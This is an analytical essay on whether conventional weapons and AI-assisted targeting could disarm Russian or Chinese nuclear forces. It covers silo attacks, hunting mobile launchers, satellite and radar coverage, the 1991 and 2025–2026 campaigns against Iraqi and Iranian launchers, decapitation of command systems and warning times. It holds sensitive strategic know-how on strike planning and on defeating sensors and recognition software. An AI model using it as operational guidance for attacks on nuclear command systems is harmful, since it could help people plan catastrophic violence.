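The technical disagreement is mostly about what counts as success. One school assumes that a conventional weapon has to hit the silo directly and break into it. Snyder cites Russian analyses that reach opposite conclusions. Some experts have suggested that American cruise missiles can already do this. Others, writing in a Russian military journal, called the threat illusory at an accuracy of three metres, even though they assumed that any direct hit would succeed. Snyder thinks a direct attack does not currently have a high chance of success. It might become feasible at an accuracy of one or two metres if the attacker could also get past any protection the defender had added, but simple measures might be enough to defeat it.

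Snyder's own case relies instead on the broader meaning of hardness, under which a silo fails when its missile can no longer launch. A nearby explosion might then be enough, even if it doesn't destroy the structure. A shot can therefore land farther from the silo and still succeed, which is how an accuracy of three metres can produce such high percentages.

Outsiders can't check how real silos and missiles would respond to an attack because the relevant design details are secret. Snyder therefore compares the effects of conventional explosions with those of nuclear explosions that a silo is thought to be unable to survive. This approach is sensible, but the result inherits any error in the estimates of how hard the silos are. Local conditions also vary between sites. The US Defense Intelligence Agency allows for this in its own nuclear calculations by giving each target some chance of surviving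 a shot that lands within the distance expected to destroy it, and some chance of being destroyed by a shot that lands farther away.

Snyder's calculation is reason enough to stop treating silos as obviously immune to conventional weapons. It does not show that an attacker could rely on a success rate above 90 per cent, because no one has tested the prediction on the silos in question. The silos' owner can judge the prediction better, since it knows their design and can run its own tests. If Russian engineers thought Snyder was right, they could strengthen the silos, and the attacker would find it hard to learn how well the improvements worked.

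### Numbers, range and surprise

An attacker that could destroy one silo could not necessarily destroy all of them in a single operation. Plesch and Galileo argue that the United States and its allies may be able to destroy all Russian and Chinese silos in this way, along with most of the two countries' other strategic nuclear forces. They call the evidence "compelling – if not conclusive". Analysts usually study Europe and East Asia separately, but Plesch and Galileo add up American and allied weapons in both regions. They also try to answer the four standard objections to their view.

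The first objection is that cruise missiles are too slow. Plesch and Galileo cite a 2009 study in which the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, found "nothing unique or compelling" about being able to strike within one hour. But that study was about what American forces need in general. It does not show that Russia would leave its missiles in their silos for the two hours or more that a cruise missile might take to reach the most remote ones.

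To the objection that radars would detect the missiles, they reply that Russian and Chinese early-warning radars are not robust, especially against stealthy weapons, though they acknowledge that China's air defences are more varied and extensive than Russia's. To the objection that conventional warheads are too weak, they reply that modern missiles can destroy hardened targets. Snyder's article, published at about the same time, supports this claim much better than the sources they cite. To the last objection, that missiles launched in retaliation would get past American defences, they reply that missile defences have been unexpectedly successful in Ukraine and the Middle East, though those defences mostly faced shorter-range missiles, not ICBMs.

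Plesch and Galileo emphasize Rapid Dragon, an American system that drops pallets of cruise missiles from ordinary cargo aircraft. It would let the United States launch many more missiles at once without buying more bombers. American forces tested it off Norway in 2022 with missiles that can fly about 1,000 kilometres. But some Russian and Chinese launch sites lie about 2,500 kilometres from the nearest border, so a cargo aircraft carrying those missiles would have to fly deep into defended airspace to reach them. Longer-range missiles would reduce this problem, and Snyder thinks the Tomahawk and JASSM could reach silos in both countries from plausible launch positions. But even Plesch and Galileo class Russia's silos as "hard to reach".

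The strongest contrary assessment is *High-precision long-range conventional systems and their impact on strategic stability* (Baklitskiy, 2020), written for the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation. It concludes that the existing American arsenal could not carry out a successful counterforce strike on Russia's strategic nuclear forces. It reports that most Russian experts agree, because the warheads are too weak, the targets are too hard to find, there are too few missiles, and the attacker could not achieve surprise.

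These reasons don't all apply equally to silos. The difficulty of finding targets protects mobile launchers, not silos, and Snyder's later work casts doubt on the claim that the warheads are too weak. The case that silos are safe therefore rests mainly on two serious obstacles, the number of missiles needed and the difficulty of achieving surprise. The attacker would have to move hundreds of missiles into range on ships and aircraft without giving Russia a reason to raise its alert, then keep the attack secret during a long flight. It would also have to do this while fighting or deterring adversaries on other fronts that need the same missiles.

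Baklitskiy makes two exceptions. First, new American ground-launched missiles near Russia's borders would increase the threat by an amount that depends on their type, number and location. Second, even existing conventional weapons could contribute to an attack that also used nuclear weapons. If cruise missiles disabled some of the silos, the attacker would have more nuclear warheads left for other targets. Russian planners seem to worry most about this combination. *The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, finds that Russian nuclear strategy is partly a response to a perceived growth in America's ability to attack nuclear forces with conventional and nuclear weapons together.

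Participants in Russia's public debate are often more alarmed. According to Carnegie's Moscow centre, some have claimed that a conventional strike could destroy 70 to 80 per cent of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, even though credible analysts in Russia's military establishment consider a disarming strike unfeasible. The analysts' judgement carries some weight because they have every professional reason to take the danger seriously, but it isn't decisive, since they might also have reasons to reassure.

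American silos could in principle face the same kind of attack, and Snyder also tested the American missiles against them to indicate what comparable Russian or Chinese weapons might do. Russia has used up much of its stock of precision missiles in Ukraine, and it is unclear whether China has enough long-range cruise missiles of sufficient quality. American allies are much closer to having the relevant weapons, since countries from Poland to Japan have bought or ordered the Tomahawk, the JASSM or both. These purchases increase the number of places from which Russia or China might be attacked.

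### What AI adds against a fixed target

AI's most discussed contribution to a disarming strike is finding targets, which helps little against silos. The main exception is China, where many of the roughly 340 silos may be empty. Software that could identify the loaded silos from satellite images and other intelligence would let an attacker use far fewer weapons. China could respond by simulating activity at the empty silos.

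AI could be more useful for accuracy. Cruise missiles were comparing the ground below them with stored maps and pictures long before current AI, so AI would improve an existing ability. By Miasnikov's figures, an attacker who reduced the error from three metres to one would need one fewer missile per silo. But if jamming would otherwise increase the error to ten metres, software that kept it at three would reduce the number needed by 15. So AI guidance would probably contribute most by preserving, in a real war, the accuracy that missiles already achieve in tests. If it also reduced the error to one or two metres, the direct attack that Snyder now doubts would become more plausible.

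Software can also plan routes and timing for hundreds of missiles launched from different places, and a swarm of cheap drones might draw fire from the defences around a silo field, but neither makes a warhead more powerful. A small drone carries only a few kilograms of explosive, however well software guides it, and Snyder's results are for warheads at least 90 times heavier.

The attacker would also struggle to confirm with AI whether the strike had worked. A silo that a bomb has torn open is easy to recognise from above. But if the attack has disabled the missile without destroying the silo, as Snyder thinks possible, a satellite image may look much the same as it would after a failed strike, and better analysis cannot recover information that the image does not contain. The attacker would have to fire again at silos whose missiles it might already have disabled, or rely on a calculation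 of the strike's effects that it had never been able to test.

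## Finding and destroying mobile missile launchers

An attacker knows where a silo is but can't be sure of disabling the missile inside it. A mobile launcher is easier to disable, since even a fairly small drone could stop it from firing, but it may have driven away before the drone arrives. Russia and China each have more than a hundred mobile ICBM launchers, so a strike that destroyed every silo but missed these launchers would not disarm either country.

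### From first sighting to strike

An attacker has to complete five steps for each launcher:

1. detect an object that might be a launcher;
2. identify it as a launcher, and not a fuel tanker, a crane or a decoy;
3. track it, or find it again after each gap in observation;
4. pass its position to a weapon, usually after a commander has approved the attack;
5. strike before it has moved out of reach.

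If each step in attacking a launcher succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 59 per cent of the time, and about 61 of 150 launchers survive. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99 per cent at every step.

The attacker is also short of time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers 20 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an ICBM, and 80 kilometres in the two hours that a cruise missile might need. AI can speed up targeting by sorting images, recognising vehicles and predicting where a launcher is likely to go, but it can't bring a satellite overhead sooner or show what is inside a tunnel.

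### The case that launchers can no longer hide

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy. They argued that better accuracy was making hardened silos more vulnerable and that better sensors were undermining concealment. They also recommended that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its nuclear arsenal.

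*Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss 2019) summarises a model for finding mobile missiles that uses North Korea as its main example. In the model, twenty radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads, on as many as 50 passes a day. Four surveillance drones outside the country's airspace and four inside it could keep about 97 per cent of the roads under continuous watch.

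The drones matter a great deal because fifty satellite passes a day leave gaps of about 29 minutes, long enough for a launcher to drive 19 kilometres. But the four drones inside North Korea would have to survive its air defences. Loss's main criticism is that the model counts a launcher as found once a sensor has it in view, and leaves out the work of recognising it among everything else on the road.

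Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, revisits the argument with more attention to AI. Sensors now collect more kinds of signal from more kinds of platform, including ground devices that pick up the sound or vibration of passing vehicles. Long-endurance drones can watch a place for hours, while a satellite takes a snapshot. Watching for longer reveals how missile units behave in peacetime, which narrows the search in a crisis. Press answers the objection that a defender can fool AI by
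arguing that better software and more data should make hiding steadily harder, because machine learning is essentially a way of finding subtle patterns in noise.

*The Standstill Conundrum* (Gottemoeller, 2021) describes a situation in which nuclear states cannot count on retaliating because their mobile missiles and submarines are no longer concealed. Rose Gottemoeller, who had been the chief American negotiator of New START and later deputy secretary general of NATO, expected this within 20 to 25 years, or between 2041 and 2046. She thought commercial imaging satellites were already beginning to expose Russian and Chinese mobile missiles, though not yet quickly enough for targeting.

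Gottemoeller expected the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to lose their concealment at about the same time, since each would work hard to keep up with the others. Press describes a less even process, in which the United States leads in many of the technologies. The difference matters because a country that could find its rival's missiles while hiding its own would be much more tempted to strike than one that was equally exposed.

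Gottemoeller also doubted that the end of concealment would make a disarming strike practical. She thought hitting many launchers on the move would be "extraordinarily difficult", if it was possible at all, and that defenders could use the new technologies to improve their decoys. Her forecast therefore mainly concerns the first three steps of the sequence. She urged governments to start discussing the problem before it arrived.

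American commanders are beginning to worry about the same problem. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats it as an open question whether the US Army's and Marine Corps' mobile launchers would survive against Chinese forces. Those launchers carry conventional missiles, but they have to hide from the same kinds of sensors as nuclear launchers do.

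### What satellites can see

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, examine most of the same technologies and are more sceptical. They accept that satellites have improved greatly. Launching a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on a Falcon Heavy rocket, and a modern imaging satellite can weigh as little as 5 kilograms. But it is unclear whether these satellites could watch every launcher at once.

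Most imaging satellites circle the earth over the poles in about 90 minutes. As 38 North's *Resolution Matters* (2023) explains, the earth turns beneath them, so each orbit covers a different strip of the surface and a satellite needs many orbits to see all of it. More satellites shorten the gap between visits. The company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites, which together can photograph a given place about six times a day on average, and it intends to raise this to 30. Even at 30 times a day, a launcher could drive about 32 kilometres between visits.

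Sharper images usually cover less ground. Planet's 150 or so smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole earth every day, but at a resolution of 4 metres. A Russian ICBM launcher is a little over 20 metres long, so it would appear only five or six pixels long and about one pixel wide. The SkySats' half-metre resolution would make it recognisable as a large vehicle of a particular shape, but someone must first decide where to point the satellite.

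Ordinary cameras also need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that these conditions hold about 30 per cent of the time over land. They checked a year of hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases. All four were clear and in daylight at the same time for only 64 of 8,760 hours, and at least three were for less than 10 per cent of the year. A disarming strike needs a view of many places at once, so cameras alone are not enough, no matter how many satellites carry them.

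Radar works at night and through cloud. A satellite with synthetic aperture radar combines the echoes it collects along its path into a detailed picture of the ground. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes, but it loses a launcher that stops. Aircraft have used both modes for decades, but they can't fly over a rival's territory in peacetime, and in war they have to survive its air defences.

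The attacker would therefore need many radar satellites. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites that would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build. It could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising this to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

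Small radar satellites are so far not much cheaper than large ones for the area they can survey. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5–10 million each, with a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that such a satellite surveys about a hundredth as much area as one of the large satellites in the 2007 study, so matching one large satellite would take about a hundred small ones, at a total cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

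Mass production could change that. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each and had more than 5,800 working in orbit by April 2024. Pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make surveillance satellites cheaper too. Fetter and Sankaran agree that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the earth's surface continuously. Enough spending on satellites can therefore largely overcome cloud, darkness and gaps between passes.

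Launchers hidden in forests or tunnels are harder to find. The short radar wavelengths that give the sharpest images mostly bounce off foliage, while longer wavelengths get through but give coarser images. Gottemoeller mentions the heavily forested Russian taiga as a hiding place. A satellite can watch the mouth of a tunnel, but it can't show how many launchers are inside or which of several exits they will use.

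### Why good software would find mostly trucks

Suppose there are 100 launchers in an area with 100,000 other large vehicles. A program recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers. It will pick out 99 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, so only 9 per cent of the vehicles it picks out are launchers, even though it classified 99 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. When the target is rare, a small error rate among the other objects can produce more false detections than true ones.

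The result depends on the software's error rate and on how many other vehicles it has to examine. The figures in the table are again for 100 launchers, assuming that the software always recognises 99 of them.

| Other vehicles mistaken for launchers | Real share of finds among 100,000 other vehicles | Real share of finds among 10 million other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
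| 0.01% | 91% | 9% |

Fetter and Sankaran give a harsher example, in which an error rate of only 0.01 per cent produces about 100 false targets for every real one. That implies about a million other objects for each launcher. That number is probably too pessimistic if the software can rule out cars and vans and examine only heavy trucks. Disguising launchers as ordinary trucks would make the problem much worse again.

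Loss adds that overall accuracy is a misleading way to score such software. In the first example, a program that never identified anything as a launcher would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. Training can push software towards this useless answer because the training pictures show far more other vehicles than launchers.

A second check with a different sensor would cut the 1,000 false finds to 10 if it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were independent. But it would also reject one more launcher, leaving 98 of the 100. For an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state, missing a launcher is worse than striking a false find, so the attacker would have to keep many of the doubtful cases on its list.

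Cheap drones could make that affordable. An attacker with thousands of them close to the launchers could attack all 1,099 vehicles the software had picked out, including the 1,000 that were not launchers. This is a better reason to have many drones than sending several at each confirmed target, which adds little after the first few. Attacking every vehicle picked out would still not destroy launchers that the software had missed or that no sensor had observed.

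### Deceiving the search

These error rates apply only if the defender does nothing to raise them. Fetter and Sankaran list many ways a defender could. Decoys and camouflage can mislead cameras, and jammers and radar-absorbing materials can interfere with radar. Satellites can locate vehicles by their radio signals, so crews can use landlines or very short transmissions. A defender could also set up hundreds of false transmitters for each real one at fairly low cost and use AI to generate convincing traffic for them.

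Making the launcher look ordinary may work even better. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile ICBM whose launcher looked like a common articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran write that even with the sharpest satellite pictures, no one could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Russia's present launchers are much larger and easier to recognise, so Russia would need a new missile and vehicle to use this method.

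Recognition software can also be fooled. Researchers have repeatedly made image classifiers fail by altering images in ways a person would hardly notice. Changes designed to fool one program often fool others, so a defender could practise on its own software without access to the attacker's. In 2020, one group of researchers defeated 13 proposed protections against such changes. Fetter and Sankaran don't conclude that the deceiver always wins, since there is some defence against every known way of fooling the software.

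Software can also fail without any deception. In a US Air Force test reported by Defense One in 2021, a target-recognition program had been trained on images of a single missile, taken at a slanting angle. When used to find several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time while reporting 90 per cent confidence. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, so the 25 per cent is a poor guide to current systems. The false confidence is more worrying, because a commander would have no obvious reason to doubt the result.

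More realistic training would reduce such failures, but a defender can hide some of its countermeasures in peacetime, and armies usually learn about them by fighting. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they fell, and the debris confused the American Patriot missile defence system, which needed 11 software changes before it worked properly against them. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state wouldn't have time for that many corrections and, as Loss points out, couldn't test its system fully on the real target without risking nuclear war.

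FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as evolving in response to each other, which is a reason to distrust forecasts that assume only the hunter's technology will improve. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable defender should be able to counter continuous surveillance, but are unsure whether governments will trust concealment enough not to build more nuclear weapons as well.

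### Hitting a target that moves

A nuclear attacker that is unsure of a launcher's position can use a barrage of warheads to destroy everything in the area the launcher could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road. Each launcher that had a choice of roads or could leave them would require at least several dozen, so an attacker would soon run out.

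A conventional attacker can't use this method, because its weapons destroy far too small an area and most are slower. A propeller-driven drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs more than eight hours to cover 1,500 kilometres. By the time it reached the place where a satellite had detected a launcher, the launcher could be on the other side of the region.

One answer is to send the weapon updates on the target's position as it flies. Some conventional missiles can already receive them. The United States has kept its nuclear missiles from doing so because an enemy might interfere with the messages or divert the weapon. Press recalls a nuclear specialist saying he wished America's enemies would let their weapons receive such updates, because the Americans would break in at once. Conventional missiles that rely on updates are vulnerable in the same way.

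The alternative is an autonomous drone with recognition software, which could fly to the right district, look for the launcher and attack without a link to a distant operator. It could find a launcher that had moved since it was last located, and it could keep working if its communications were jammed. But it would still need to start close enough to arrive in time, stay in the air long enough to search, and survive the air defences around the launcher. Small, cheap drones have short ranges, while larger ones that can circle for a day are expensive and much easier to shoot down.

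### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

The classic test of these ideas is the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired conventionally armed Scud ballistic missiles from mobile launchers. Loss reports that the American-led coalition flew roughly 1,500 strikes against the launchers during the 43-day campaign. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more.

The official *Gulf War Air Power Survey* later concluded that it was impossible to confirm that coalition aircraft had destroyed even one mobile launcher. Aircrews had usually hit something, but most or all of these targets appeared to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers to the aircraft's sensors. This was an example of the base-rate problem, which the Iraqis deliberately made worse by using decoys. They also drove their launchers away quickly after firing.

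The sensors of 1991 were poor by current standards, and Loss notes that other scholars consider the episode a bad analogy for modern mobile ICBMs. American forces prepared much more carefully for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Fifteen intelligence agencies and military commands worked together to map likely launch areas, routes and hiding places. But no Scuds appeared, so the new methods went untested. A much better test came in Iran more than twenty years later.

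### The campaigns against Iranian launchers

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and made destroying Iran's missile launchers a central aim of the 12-day war. *Ballistic Missile Launchers* (Atashjameh, 2025) reports that, during the fighting, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Israel had destroyed more than half of the launchers, and Israeli military officials said about two thirds were out of action.

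Atashjameh doubted that such losses would last. Iran builds many of its launchers on commercial lorries and trailers, which are cheap, easy to replace and hard to pick out in civilian traffic. When the next war began, on 28 February 2026, Israel estimated that Iran had about 470 launchers. Iran had replaced many of its losses within eight months, lost fewer launchers than Israel claimed, or both.

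The second campaign was much larger. The United States and Israel attacked for nearly 40 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. By early April they had hit more than 12,300 targets of all kinds, according to Rediff's *US intel report counters Trump on Iran's missile capability* (2026), or roughly 350 a day. At the end of the campaign, the Israeli military said about 330 of the 470 launchers were out of action. According to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. officials say Iran retains significant military capability despite heavy losses*, more than 230 of these were destroyed and about 100 were trapped behind bombed tunnel entrances.

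CNN's Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported in April on a less optimistic American intelligence assessment, which found that roughly half of the launchers were still intact, possibly including some that the strikes had buried. The Israeli figures are similar if the 100 trapped launchers count as intact, which leaves about 240 of 470, or 51 per cent. A later American estimate put the intact share at about 60 per cent, which would mean that roughly 190 launchers had been destroyed. So the most successful launcher hunt on record probably destroyed between 40 and 50 per cent of its targets, and temporarily trapped many more.

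Soon after the ceasefire, Iran began digging out the tunnels where its launchers were trapped. By May, American intelligence had concluded that Iran could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, according to a New York Times report cited in The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* (2026). Truthout's *Iran’s Missile Arsenal Still Intact, Reports Say, Contradicting Trump’s Claims* reports that Iran had also regained access to most of its mobile launchers.

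The campaign reduced Iranian fire. Iran lost about half of its launchers and had to fire more slowly, according to *Evaluating the Damage to Iran’s Ballistic Missile Arsenal* (2026) from FDD, a Washington institute that sees a strong argument for further strikes. Towards the end, Iran relied increasingly on attack drones to keep up its strikes and save missiles. But it never stopped firing missiles, and a barrage caused damage in the Israeli city of Petah Tikva on 2 April, almost five weeks into the war.

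Destroying half of the launchers helped Israel a great deal, because fewer missiles meant fewer deaths and less strain on its missile defences. An attacker facing nuclear missiles would need to destroy far more than half.

Much of the limited success depended on control of the air. In June 2025, Israel announced within days that it had air superiority over Tehran, and it used drones over Iran to look for launchers. Control of the air let it watch launch areas and strike targets soon after finding them, without having to send missiles from far away. The attackers probably could not have hit 350 targets a day in 2026 if Iran's air defences had still been working well.

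AI's contribution is much harder to judge because the loss figures from FDD and CNN do not separate launchers that software found from those that pilots, drone operators or informants found. The campaigns show what a modern air force can do with all its sensors and weapons, including AI, but they are weak evidence about AI or drone swarms in particular.

### What carries over to Russia

Iran's experience shows that mobility alone no longer protects a launcher from an enemy who can fly overhead for weeks, and that underground shelters can become traps. Both points apply to Russia in principle. In some ways Russia's launchers would be easier to find and destroy. Russia has fewer than half as many mobile ICBM launchers as Iran had launchers in February 2026, they are large, specialised vehicles that look nothing like commercial lorries, and many of them are in their garrisons in peacetime. Fetter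 and Sankaran warn that if satellites could detect a country preparing to disperse its launchers, a rival might see a last chance to attack before they left.

The biggest difference between the 2026 campaign against Iran and a disarming strike on Russia is the time available. The campaign lasted nearly 40 days, and the attackers could return to a launch area after each failure. A strike on Russia would have to destroy most of its targets within hours, before Russian leaders decided to retaliate. The Iranian launchers were also exposed because they had to come out of hiding and fire repeatedly to be useful in a long conventional war, and sensors can detect each launch. A nuclear launcher needs to fire only once, and by then the attacker has failed to prevent retaliation.

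An attacker also could not count on controlling the air. Russia is about ten times the size of Iran, and its air defences are much stronger than those Israel and the United States faced there. Russia's failures to stop Ukrainian drones show that aircraft can get through, but getting through once is far easier than patrolling over missile divisions deep inside the country. Without such patrols, the attacker would depend on satellites to find the launchers and on long flights to reach them. Trying to win control of the air first would give Russia ample warning.

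The attacker would also need the weapons. CBS News' *U.S. has used nearly all its stockpile of long-range missiles* reported in August 2026 that the United States had used almost all of its long-range missiles in the Iran war. It can replace them, but for now it would have trouble attacking Russia's silos with conventional missiles, let alone the mobile launchers too.

The same success rate against Russia would still leave it with a large force. If an attacker put 70 per cent of Russia's 198 mobile launchers out of action, as Israel claimed to have done in Iran, about 59 would remain, able to deliver nearly 180 warheads at three each. If it destroyed only half, as American intelligence first estimated for Iran, 99 launchers with nearly 300 warheads would remain. A small nuclear state that has lost control of its airspace is more vulnerable, which made North Korea a sensible choice for Lieber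 and Press's model.

The attacker's leaders would also need to know how well the strike had worked. In June 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says* quoted President Trump as saying he knew "almost to the number" how many weapons Iran still had. By November, American intelligence put Iran's stock at between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*. Even the lower figure was more than half of the estimated pre-war total. New production explains only part of the difference from Trump's 21%, since a recent estimate put Iran's capacity at about 50 missiles a month. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, said that such counts can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

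## Warning, command posts and the chance to launch first

Even a very successful hunt would probably leave Russia with dozens of mobile launchers. Their crews can retaliate only if they receive an order to fire, so an attacker might try to stop the order instead of finding every launcher.

### From the sensors to the crews

Satellites and radars send data to a warning centre, where officers judge whether an apparent attack is real. If they think it is, they contact the country's leader, and senior commanders explain the threat and the possible responses. If the leader orders a launch, a command centre turns the order into a short coded message, and the missile crews check its codes before they fire.

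In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons and does not need anyone else's agreement. Two officers staff each underground launch centre, and neither can launch alone. In Russia, the president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff reportedly each have a portable terminal connected to the command system, but outsiders do not know whether the president needs the agreement of the other two.

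A decapitating strike is an attack meant to kill the people who could order retaliation, or to cut them off from their forces. It is tempting because it needs fewer successes than destroying every launcher. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of destroying each of 150 launchers has only about a 1 in 7 million chance of destroying them all. If the country has ten independent links for sending the order, and the attacker has the same 90 per cent chance of cutting each one, the chance of cutting all ten is about 35 per cent. Cutting the links for a few hours might be enough, because slower weapons could reach the launchers in that time.

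But a single surviving link could carry the order to every missile. If the country had 30 links, the chance of cutting them all would fall to about 4 per cent, and the attacker could not be sure how many there were. Even if the attack succeeded, it might leave no one with the authority to surrender or to stop the surviving forces from firing.

### Backups, delegated authority and Perimeter

States harden, move and duplicate their command systems, much as they do their missiles. American command aircraft can relay launch orders, and can launch ICBMs themselves if the underground centres no longer work. Russia also has command aircraft and mobile command posts. In *For Better or for Worse* (2019), the nuclear policy specialist James Acton considers airborne command posts the least vulnerable means of communication.

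Boost-glide weapons are launched by rocket and then glide through the upper atmosphere at hypersonic speed. Some Russian experts fear that a small number of them could destroy Russia's main command centres. In the Russian chapter of *Entanglement* (Acton, Arbatov and colleagues, 2017), a collection of Russian, Chinese and American views of such dangers, Alexey Arbatov, the retired general Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov called this fear unfounded because Russia's command system has many backups and some of its centres could withstand even a direct nuclear hit. They also thought the system was too isolated for cyber attacks to disable it, and worried more about interference that created a false warning.

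The United States may have had fewer backups. Acton (2018), in *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review*, warned that the country would soon rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces, with a handful of ground stations and aircraft as backup. The country has since begun launching small missile-tracking satellites into low orbit, which should reduce this dependence.

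A government can also arrange for someone else to give the order if its leader is dead or out of reach. Declassified documents show that President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders in the late 1950s to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to reach the president. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Any current American or Russian plans for delegating authority are secret.

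Russia's best-known safeguard is Perimeter. The Soviet Union tested it in the 1980s, and in 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that it was on duty. Perimeter uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. They broadcast the launch order in flight, so the order can reach missiles whose normal communication links have failed.

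The conditions for using Perimeter are much less certain. The fullest accounts come from former Soviet officers, above all Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system. According to Yarynich, the leadership had to activate it during a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and communication links to the General Staff failed, a small crew in a deep bunker could launch the command rockets. Russia has not confirmed that the current system works this way.

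If Perimeter still requires evidence of nuclear explosions, a conventional strike that cut off the leadership might not meet its conditions. But those conditions are secret, and Russia has had decades to change them and an obvious reason to do so. An attacker could not safely assume that they still apply.

### Flight time and warning time

A leader has much less time to decide than the half hour an ICBM takes to arrive. According to Acton and colleagues, radars can confirm the missile's path only 10 to 15 minutes before impact. If confirmation comes 12 minutes before impact, officers need three minutes to assess it and brief the leader, and sending the order and firing the missiles takes another four, the leader has five minutes to decide.

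Longer flights do not always give more warning.

| Weapon | Flight time | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM | about 30 minutes | satellites soon after launch, radars 10–15 minutes before impact |
| Boost-glide weapon fired at Russia from the United States | 40–60 minutes | satellites soon after launch, warning radars 3–4 minutes before impact |
| Subsonic cruise missile fired from near Russia | 2–2.5 hours | from hours to a few minutes, depending on radar coverage |
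| Propeller-driven drone flying 1,500 km | more than 8 hours | from hours to well under half an hour, depending on radar coverage |
| Drone hidden near its target | minutes | possibly none |

A boost-glide weapon flies for longer than an ICBM, but too low for warning radars to detect it until the last few minutes. If Russia needed seven minutes to brief its leader, send the order and fire, it would have to launch on satellite warning alone, without waiting for the radars. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov thought the resulting danger of war through a false alarm was probably the greatest risk boost-glide weapons created. In 1983, sunlight reflected from clouds set off a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, and the radars detected nothing.

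A second sensor makes false alarms less likely to be confirmed, but shared software can undo much of that benefit. If satellites and radars each give a false alarm in one hour out of every 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same hour about once in 114 years. If the same software combines their data and adds an error of its own once in every 100,000 hours, a false alarm that appears to come from both sensors will occur about once in ten years. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* raises this kind of concern about China, where experts want to merge data from different sensors and are optimistic that AI can recognise false alarms. In the United States, according to Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, bringing AI into nuclear operations is a lower priority than other military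 uses.

Cruise missiles and drones do not produce the long, hot plume that warning satellites look for, so the defender has to detect them in flight. The curve of the earth limits how far a ground radar can see a low target. The greatest distance in kilometres is roughly

4.1 × (√*h* + √*H*),

where *h* is the height of the antenna and *H* the height of the target, both in metres. A radar with its antenna 30 metres above flat ground can see a target flying at 50 metres from about 51 kilometres away. A cruise missile at 900 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about three and a half minutes, and a drone at 180 kilometres an hour takes 17. If the only radar stood near the missiles, it would give less warning of the cruise missile than of an ICBM, even though the cruise missile had been flying at least four times as long.

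Radars near the border, radar aircraft and observers on the ground can lengthen the warning to hours. They are also more likely to notice a large attack than a small one. If each drone had a 1 per cent chance of being seen early, the chance of seeing at least one of 500 would be more than 99 per cent. An attacker can avoid the long flight by hiding drones close to their targets, as Ukraine did before its 2025 attack on Russian bomber bases, but each extra drone smuggled in raises the risk of discovery before the attack.

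### Would a government launch because of a conventional attack?

Leaders have more reason to wait when the approaching weapons are slow and conventional. Five hundred drones might destroy some launchers, but they would not destroy the country, and leaders could disperse launchers and put bombers in the air while the drones approached. Russian military analysts cited by Acton and colleagues argued that cruise missiles could not disarm Russia in a single wave or even a single day, so Russia could retaliate while the attack continued.

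Launch-on-warning systems also monitor mainly for ballistic missiles. The Jamestown Foundation judges that China wants to detect cruise missiles and stealth aircraft to shoot them down, and probably not to launch nuclear missiles before an attack arrives.

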